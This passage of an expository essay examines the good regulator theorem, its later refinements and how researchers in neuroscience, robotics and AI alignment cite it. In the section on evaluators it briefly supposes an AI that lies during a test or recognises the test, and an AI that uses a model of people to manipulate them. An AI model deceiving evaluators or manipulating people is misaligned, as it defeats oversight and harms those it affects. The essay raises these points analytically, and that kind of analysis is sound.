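Virgo and colleagues allow trivial models, which lets them explain the apparent counterexamples from artificial life but leaves their definition open to the triviality objection.

With their definition, an observer can distinguish a trivial model from a substantial one by its belief map, which is constant for the doorstop but changes with the evidence for the detective. But the theorem's conclusion is the same for both, so a researcher who wants to show that a brain must have a substantial model still needs a separate argument that the brain's task requires different beliefs in different cases.

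An observer can also easily attribute consistent beliefs to an agent that fails. The agent and environment can never leave the set of all possible pairs of their states, so an observer can always describe the agent as permanently ignorant of everything. The further requirement that the agent believe its goal is met excludes most failures.

### What the observer chooses

The system's dynamics are physical facts that an experimenter can test, but the observer chooses the good set G. If the agent is a robot, its designer may choose G as a specification, and if it is an organism, a biologist may choose G to represent a hypothesis about its evolution.

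The observer must also choose K, since there may be several regulating sets. For the doorstop, K could contain only the resting position. The doorstop would then be interpreted as certain of the door's position, with nothing to forget. Combining all the regulating sets gives the largest one, and the vaguest beliefs. A smaller set may be more useful, because it may be easier to prove that the system never leaves it.

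The agent's beliefs don't have to be about its real environment. The theorem guarantees an interpretation in which the attributed model matches the environment exactly, but a simpler model may also work. For the doorstop, a model with a single state, "held open", is enough. An observer can also interpret the agent as having beliefs about an imaginary environment if the agent would regulate that environment successfully.

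The observer also has some choice over which part to call the agent, because the definition of regulation is nearly symmetrical. With small changes to the order of events within each step, an observer could treat the door as the agent, with beliefs about the doorstop.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Virgo and colleagues connect their approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of his ideas, describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses what the thing is built to do. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The summary quotes Dennett as saying that a belief's existence can be "confirmed only by an assessment of the success of that strategy".

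Dennett's test is whether attributing beliefs to a system helps predict its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces this with a test of whether the system's dynamics are consistent with the beliefs and goals of a rational agent. The 2025 theorem also uses a consistency test, so it can't exclude the doorstop. The beliefs attributed to a doorstop are perfectly consistent, even though they don't help anyone predict its behaviour.

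In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show that consistency between a system's behaviour and the beliefs attributed to it establishes little on its own. In their framework, an observer attributes to a system an imagined environment and a signal of success. The system counts as rational if it maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once. They prove that for any deterministic behaviour, some attribution makes it the only optimal behaviour (details are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, 2025). The observer need only suppose that the system believes any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible.

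A clockwork toy can be uniquely optimal for some goal, so being optimal for a goal doesn't distinguish agents from other deterministic systems. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't identify which attributions are better or more natural, a distinction Dennett would regard as essential. They suspect the answer may involve limits on an agent's memory and other resources.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in this framework. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. It either succeeds on its first step and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y, and it can't tell which has happened. On the next step, action A succeeds only in X and action B only in Y. Even if X has a probability of 0.9, the agent should take B, because in X it has nothing more to gain. It then behaves like an agent that is certain it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues therefore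 update the attributed beliefs as if the agent knew it had not yet succeeded, a rule they call value-laden filtering.

This rule can fail when the agent has limited memory. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, but tossing a fair coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues show that in a similar problem, no attribution for the best random policy updates by value-laden filtering. The problem is also an exception to Ashby and Conant's view that a regulator gains nothing from randomness.

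### Interpretations with probabilities

The idea of a belief map came from work that did use probabilities. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) assign a probability distribution to each state of a machine. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the new state's distribution is the one Bayes' rule gives.

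One of their examples is a machine that stores the number of heads it has received minus the number of tails. An observer could interpret it as trying to find out whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time, with both equally likely at first. When the difference is d, the probability that the rate is 75% is 3ᵈ/(3ᵈ + 1), so a difference of 2 represents a belief of 0.9. Another observer might suppose that the possible rates are two thirds and one third, in which case the same difference represents a belief of 0.8 in the higher rate. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the machine's dynamics favours either.

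The beliefs can also be consistent but wrong. If the tosses always alternate between heads and tails, the count alternates between 1 and 0. The first observer would say that the machine's belief switches between 0.75 and 0.5 and never reflects the pattern.

Noise can make a non-trivial interpretation impossible. After a given state and input, Bayes' rule allows only one new belief. If the machine might move at random to any of its states, they must all represent that belief. Virgo and colleagues (2021) therefore find that a finite machine can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. A memory that noise could scramble completely would fail this test, even if such scrambling almost never happened.

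### Limits of the 2025 theorem

The 2025 theorem covers only deterministic systems in discrete time. Virgo and colleagues expect it to be easy to extend to systems with several possible next states, but they don't see an obvious way to extend it to systems in which those states have probabilities.

Suppose a thermostat is in a draughty house where a strong enough gust could always push the temperature out of range. If K has to allow for every possible gust, no regulating set exists, even if a gust that strong comes only once a century. An observer could make the system deterministic by including all future gusts in the environment's state. K would then contain only the sequences of gusts that the thermostat can handle, and the thermostat would count as a good regulator. But the beliefs attributed to it would include that no gust too strong for it will ever come.

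Beliefs without probabilities also leave out most of what matters to a regulator that acts on likelihoods. In the earlier betting example, the horse might win or lose after any of the four inspection results, so the attributed belief would be the same each time, although the probability of a win ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. Such a belief map can't explain why the bettor should buy a ticket after one result and refuse it after another.

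*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) applies the theorem to observers in hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. It restates the 2025 result without extending it to random systems, and correctly describes the observers' beliefs as an outsider's interpretation. A doorstop also satisfies the theorem, so showing that one of these observers satisfies it gives little information about how the observer learns.

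## How the theorem has been cited

People usually cite the good regulator theorem to support claims about prediction or planning. The 1970 proof shows only that there is an optimal regulator whose action is a function of the system's state. Later theorems provide some of the missing support for several of these claims, but only under their own conditions.

### Citation counts

A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post, *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the 1970 paper had been cited 1,317 times. The commenter had looked for good critiques and found none, and suspected that people saw the paper's confident title and high citation count and assumed someone else had checked the proof.

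The count is consistent with this suspicion but can't confirm it. It doesn't distinguish papers that reject the title's claim from papers that rely on it, and a passing mention counts the same as an argument that depends on the theorem. It also leaves out people who repeat the title as a slogan without citing the paper.

The links to Wentworth's post are just as mixed. By December 2025, 25 other posts and 21 comments had linked to it. The posts include Harwood's work on the theorem, but also two issues of a newsletter and a list of voting results. We have to read what people wrote to find out what they think the theorem proves.

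### Managers, keys and locks

Stafford Beer founded management cybernetics, which applies ideas like Ashby's to organizations. He and his successors concluded from the theorem that managers need a model of the organization they run. A manager would want a model that shows what a price cut or a reorganization is likely to do before anyone tries it.

The 1970 theorem doesn't supply this. A manager who approves every request counts as a model of the company under the theorem's definition, since a constant decision is a function of the company's state. Wentworth's theorem about memory fits a manager's situation better, because managers read reports before they know which decisions they will face. But it applies only to a memory that stores as little as possible, and a company can cheaply keep all its reports.

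Daniel Scholten, who wrote the primer on the theorem, also wrote "Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens", a paper that the 2021 blog post *good regulator theorem* lists in its references. The title's comparison works well if each lock in a building opens only with its own key, because a locksmith could then work out the arrangement of a lock's pins from the cuts in its key. A master key, which corresponds to a constant regulator in the theorem, opens every lock just as reliably, but nobody can tell from it which door its owner wants to open.

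### Brains that look ahead

Conant and Ashby hoped to contribute to a "theoretical neurology", and many psychologists and neuroscientists have since cited their theorem or the internal model principle. Thobani lists Moray (1999), Seth (2015), Barrett (2017) and Graziano and colleagues (2020), among others.

Thobani's clearest example is a 2013 paper in which Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada cite the theorem as proof that the brain needs internal models to regulate its interactions with the environment. The paper is about prospection, or forming expectations about the future and simulating possible futures. Thobani points out that prospection needs a much stronger kind of model than the theorem provides.

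The 1970 theorem's setting has one state, one action and one outcome, with no rule for what happens next, so there is no future to simulate. Blinking when a puff of air reaches the eye meets the theorem's condition, because the blink is a function of the puff, but it doesn't require imagining anything. The later results about agents with many long-term goals do involve predictions, but they don't show that an agent chooses by running simulations.

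Piantadosi (2021), another of Thobani's examples, cites the theorem as showing that a regulator must contain a model whose dynamics mirror those of the system. The internal model principle is a better citation for this claim, provided that the brain meets its assumptions, because it deals with dynamics and the 1970 theorem does not.

Virgo and colleagues also see the theorem's influence in some work on the free energy principle, including papers by Friston (2019) and Da Costa and colleagues (2021). The principle describes living things as minimizing a quantity called free energy, which depends on a model of how their sensations arise. Friston and colleagues have taken the model to consist of the agent's own dynamics, including its actions. This is a weaker requirement than prospection, and a mapping from states to actions is at least a step towards meeting it. But a single mapping doesn't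 determine how an agent's internal state changes over time.

### Being a model and having a model

Seth and Tsakiris (2018) distinguish between systems that are models and systems that have models. In Virgo and colleagues' account, a regulator is a model if it behaves like a simplified version of the system it controls, and it has a model if its internal states encode some kind of prior, meaning what it expects before the next piece of evidence arrives.

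Suppose a clockwork wheel opens greenhouse vents a little further each week until July and then gradually closes them. The wheel's position follows the seasons, so the wheel is a model of the year. Now suppose a gardener thinks there is a 30% chance of frost tonight and raises this to 80% after hearing the forecast. The gardener has a model of the weather. The wheel and the gardener might set the vents the same way on most days.

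An observer can show that the wheel is a model by comparing its positions with the seasons. To show that the gardener has a model, the observer needs to find internal states that change as expectations should when evidence arrives. The 1970 theorem supports only a weak version of the first claim. Wentworth's theorem about memory comes closer to supporting the second, since each value of the memory corresponds to one posterior.

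Virgo and colleagues say their theorem shows that every good regulator has a model. But they acknowledge that the result could count as "is a model" in Seth and Tsakiris's terms, because the observer supplies the beliefs. An observer could equally say that the clockwork wheel believes it is June. The distinction between having a model and being one is therefore only as clear as the rules for deciding when a state encodes an expectation.

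*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) covers both possibilities by stating that an adaptive organism must "have, or embody" a model of its environment. It allows for a wide range of models. Some encode how the environment changes in response to actions, while simpler ones mostly concern the actions themselves and are still enough for an organism to thrive. This is a sensible way to describe the variety of nervous systems, but the theorem doesn't indicate where any particular organism falls in the range.

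### From "be" to "contain"

Conant and Ashby's title states that a regulator must be a model of the system, but people often restate this as a claim that it must contain one. If the regulator is a model, its behaviour as a whole should correspond to the system, whereas if it contains a model, some part of it should, and a researcher could hope to find that part and study it separately. The 1970 proof doesn't cover the regulator's internal structure, so it can't show that any such part exists.

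Recent examples include Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026). They word the requirement differently and use it for different purposes:

| Source | What a good regulator must do | Use of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Alicea and colleagues | "Contain a good approximation" of the system | To guide the design of AI world models |
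| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | "Have a good model" of its environment | To explain what control requires |
| *From Maps to Metabolism* | "Contain a model" of the system | To reject an argument for machine consciousness |

Alicea and colleagues describe good regulation as a one-to-one match between the states of the regulator and those of the system, maintained by feedback. The 1970 proof requires neither a one-to-one match nor feedback. In the earlier example with three states and two actions, the best regulator has to treat two of the states alike.

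They also warn that a regulator can have too many states. They compare a three-state regulator of a six-state system with a 20-state regulator of a three-state system, and consider the second a poor model because most of its states match nothing. In the 1970 theorem, extra actions do no harm because an optimal regulator doesn't have to use them. Extra states might well be a problem for an AI that has to learn which ones to use, but showing this would take a theorem about learning. Alicea and colleagues are more cautious about the match itself, and question whether it can hold for irregular processes such as avalanches in a sandpile, where sudden bursts push the regulator away from equilibrium.

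*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a decision-maker as something that maps sensed inputs to interventions. It then cites the theorem to show that the decision-maker needs a good model, and argues that a good decision must consider its future effects. But when the input is the system's state, such a mapping is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the description, and the requirement to consider future effects needs separate support.

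A similar gap appears in *Business World Model* (2026), which quotes the 1970 title as a root of the modern idea of a world model, something an AI agent uses to try out scenarios before acting. The paper correctly notes that the title doesn't require an exact copy of the system. But it adds that good control requires an internal predictive model, although a simple thermostat controls a room's temperature well without predicting anything.

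*From Maps to Metabolism* rejects the argument that a system that regulates its environment well must contain a model, and that containing a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience. The paper replies that a condition necessary for regulation need not be sufficient for consciousness, and that nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious. This answers the second claim, but the paper fully accepts the first. It didn't need to, because the 1970 theorem doesn't establish that claim.

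Other papers state the theorem's limits when they cite it. Before presenting his own version, Ruffini reports the criticism that the original defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof doesn't clearly establish its main claim. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* says that the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators and assumes perfect knowledge of the state. Even so, it calls such a regulator a "homomorphic image" of the system, which suggests that the mapping preserves some structure, though the 1970 proof doesn't show this.

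### Robots and learning agents

In 2020 the roboticist Christopher Atkeson wrote a paper of advice for new graduate students. According to Thobani, it cites the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

This matters to students because they have to choose between model-based and model-free methods. A robot using a model-based method learns to predict what its actions will do and uses the predictions to plan, while one using a model-free method learns which actions tend to earn rewards. If "model" has its 1970 meaning, Atkeson's claim holds for any policy that assigns one action to each state, so it gives no reason to prefer either method.

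*Good regulator theorem* makes nearly the same point. A description of an environment that gives only the best action in each state is essentially the theorem's "model", and model-free methods already learn something very similar. A robot vacuum cleaner might learn to turn when it meets a wall and to return to its dock when its battery is low. These rules contain no prediction of where the robot will be after it turns.

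Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, better support a claim like Atkeson's. They ask whether model-free learning is enough for flexible behaviour, and conclude that an agent that does well at a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model, however it was trained. Having an optimal policy for one task isn't enough to show that an agent has learned such a model.

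A later revision of the paper is titled *General agents contain world models*. "Contain" is easier to defend here than in restatements of the 1970 theorem, because a researcher can extract the model from the agent's policy, though not from any particular part of the agent.

Yamin and colleagues cite the 1970 title as the "classical statement" of the view that world models are necessary. They then note that in these later results the agent knows which task or domain it faces. A researcher recovers the model by changing the task and observing how the agent's policy changes. Yamin and colleagues wanted a result for agents that have to infer the domain from experience, so their own theorems concern memory.

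### What selection produces

Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, want to know what will go on inside very capable systems. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed looking for theorems about the kinds of agent that evolution, machine-learning training or economic competition tend to produce. He listed the good regulator theorem and his own "Gooder Regulator" theorem as existing examples, but wrote that the theorems so far had "various holes". Two days later, he put the Gooder Regulator theorem first in a longer list, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*.

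This use depends less on the 1970 result than the psychologists' use does, because Wentworth cited it as an early example of a type of theorem he wanted to improve. In an interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he explains the aim using *E. coli*. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe it as keeping an internal model of its surroundings, but their equations describe only a system of chemical reactions. Wentworth wants mathematics that shows when the biologists' description is justified.

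He also says in the interview that optimal behaviour alone doesn't require much internal structure. A system could encrypt everything it senses, process what looks like noise, and decrypt the result before acting. He expects recognizable structure to come from selection for strategies that still work after small changes in the data, or for designs that still work after small changes in their parameters.

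Some readers drew stronger conclusions. One commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* argued that training would favour parts of a neural network that compress early information and store it for later use. The commenter acknowledged that the training data might not be varied enough to make every difference between posteriors matter, but suggested that the network would store whatever had mattered so far. The earlier claim that trained networks will build internal models of their environments rested on this reasoning.

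Wentworth replied that the points were basically correct, but that applying the theorem would require carefully choosing which parts of a network count as the regulator, the memory and so on. Even then, the theorem would cover only exactly optimal networks.

Harwood makes narrower claims. He describes his generalization of the 1970 theorem as a result about behaviour and doesn't infer a world model from it. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) considers whether that principle could count as a selection theorem and leaves open the question of structure. The relevant structure is a world model combined with a search process and some representation of values.

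### Evaluators and human values

An August 2025 post, *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, applies the theorem to tests of AI systems. It treats the evaluator as a regulator that should produce "pass" when the AI has some property, such as having fixed a bug, and "fail" otherwise. More realistic tests include more of a real working environment, and tests of physical tasks may eventually need full simulations. Testing for honesty would require a partial model of the AI itself, because an AI that lies during a test may intend to deceive, or may have recognized the test and concluded that it was supposed to lie.

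A commenter replied that they didn't understand the connection to the theorem. Hidden properties are hard to measure in any science, and the commenter proposes measuring simple things and validating them extensively, for example by changing the prompt and checking whether the result stays the same.

The commenter's doubt seems justified. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" carries at most 1 bit, however complicated the AI is, so the 1970 theorem gives no reason to expect a good evaluator to be complex. Wentworth's theorem would be relevant if evaluators had to decide what to remember before they knew which questions they would need to answer, but they can often keep the full record of a test.

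Another commenter on LessWrong takes the theorem to imply that an AI aligned with human values must model how people form and revise those values, because a fixed list of values would fail in new situations. No version of the theorem implies this, though it may be good advice. The commenter also asks whether such an AI regulates its own outputs or the people they affect. This question is more useful, because anyone who applies the theorem must first specify the system and the outcome. An AI that regulates people could use an accurate model of them to manipulate them.

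### A selection theorem from 2026

A reader who reviewed Wentworth's proposal for research on selection theorems a couple of years later had seen little further work on them. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) takes up the proposal and proves several such theorems. He cites the 1970 theorem for the claim that regulation requires modelling, and groups it with results that need strong axioms, cover only exactly optimal regulators, or don't establish anything about internal representations.

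His method is to give the agent bets. Suppose the agent has to choose between two bets, one of which wins with probability u and the other with probability 1 − u. Let m be the distance of u from one half, and let w be the probability that the agent chooses the worse bet. Its regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses, is

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

Suppose the better of two bets wins 90% of the time and the other wins the remaining 10%. An agent that chooses the worse bet 10% of the time has a success rate of 0.82 instead of 0.9, a relative shortfall, or regret, of about 0.089. If the better bet wins only 55% of the time, an agent with the same regret could be choosing wrongly almost half the time. Low regret is therefore strong evidence that an agent can tell two bets apart if one is clearly better, but not if their odds are close.

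In the first theorem, the agent sees the state of its environment. It bets on whether an action will lead to a particular next state at most k times or more than k times in n attempts, and then makes the attempts. If the true probability is 0.3 and n is 100, the best choice changes from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 30. A researcher who varies k can therefore estimate the probability from the agent's choices. Nayebi proves that, across all states and actions, the average error of such estimates is small if n is large and the agent's average regret is low. He doesn't require the agent to do well on every bet, and it may choose at random.

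When n is 1, the bets reveal only whether the probability is above or below one half. Nayebi connects this with the old objection that a constant policy can satisfy the good regulator theorem. In his view, such policies can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires coordination over several steps. Yet a constant policy can succeed at some long tasks, as the fixed putter would on a course of a thousand sloping greens. Constant policies fail in Nayebi's setting because the right bet changes with k. He acknowledges this dependence on the tests elsewhere in the paper, writing that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test.

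His results on memory apply when the agent can't see the full state. Suppose a bet wins with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, and the opposite bet is also available. An agent with the same memory after both histories has to choose between the bets with the same probabilities after either one. Averaged over the two histories, it chooses wrongly half the time, and its average regret is 0.44. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually have different memories after the two histories.

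Unlike Wentworth's theorem, Nayebi's doesn't require exact optimality or a penalty for storing information, so an agent's memory may contain irrelevant detail. To show that two agents' memories must match up to relabelling, Nayebi also has to assume that neither stores any distinction the tests don't require.
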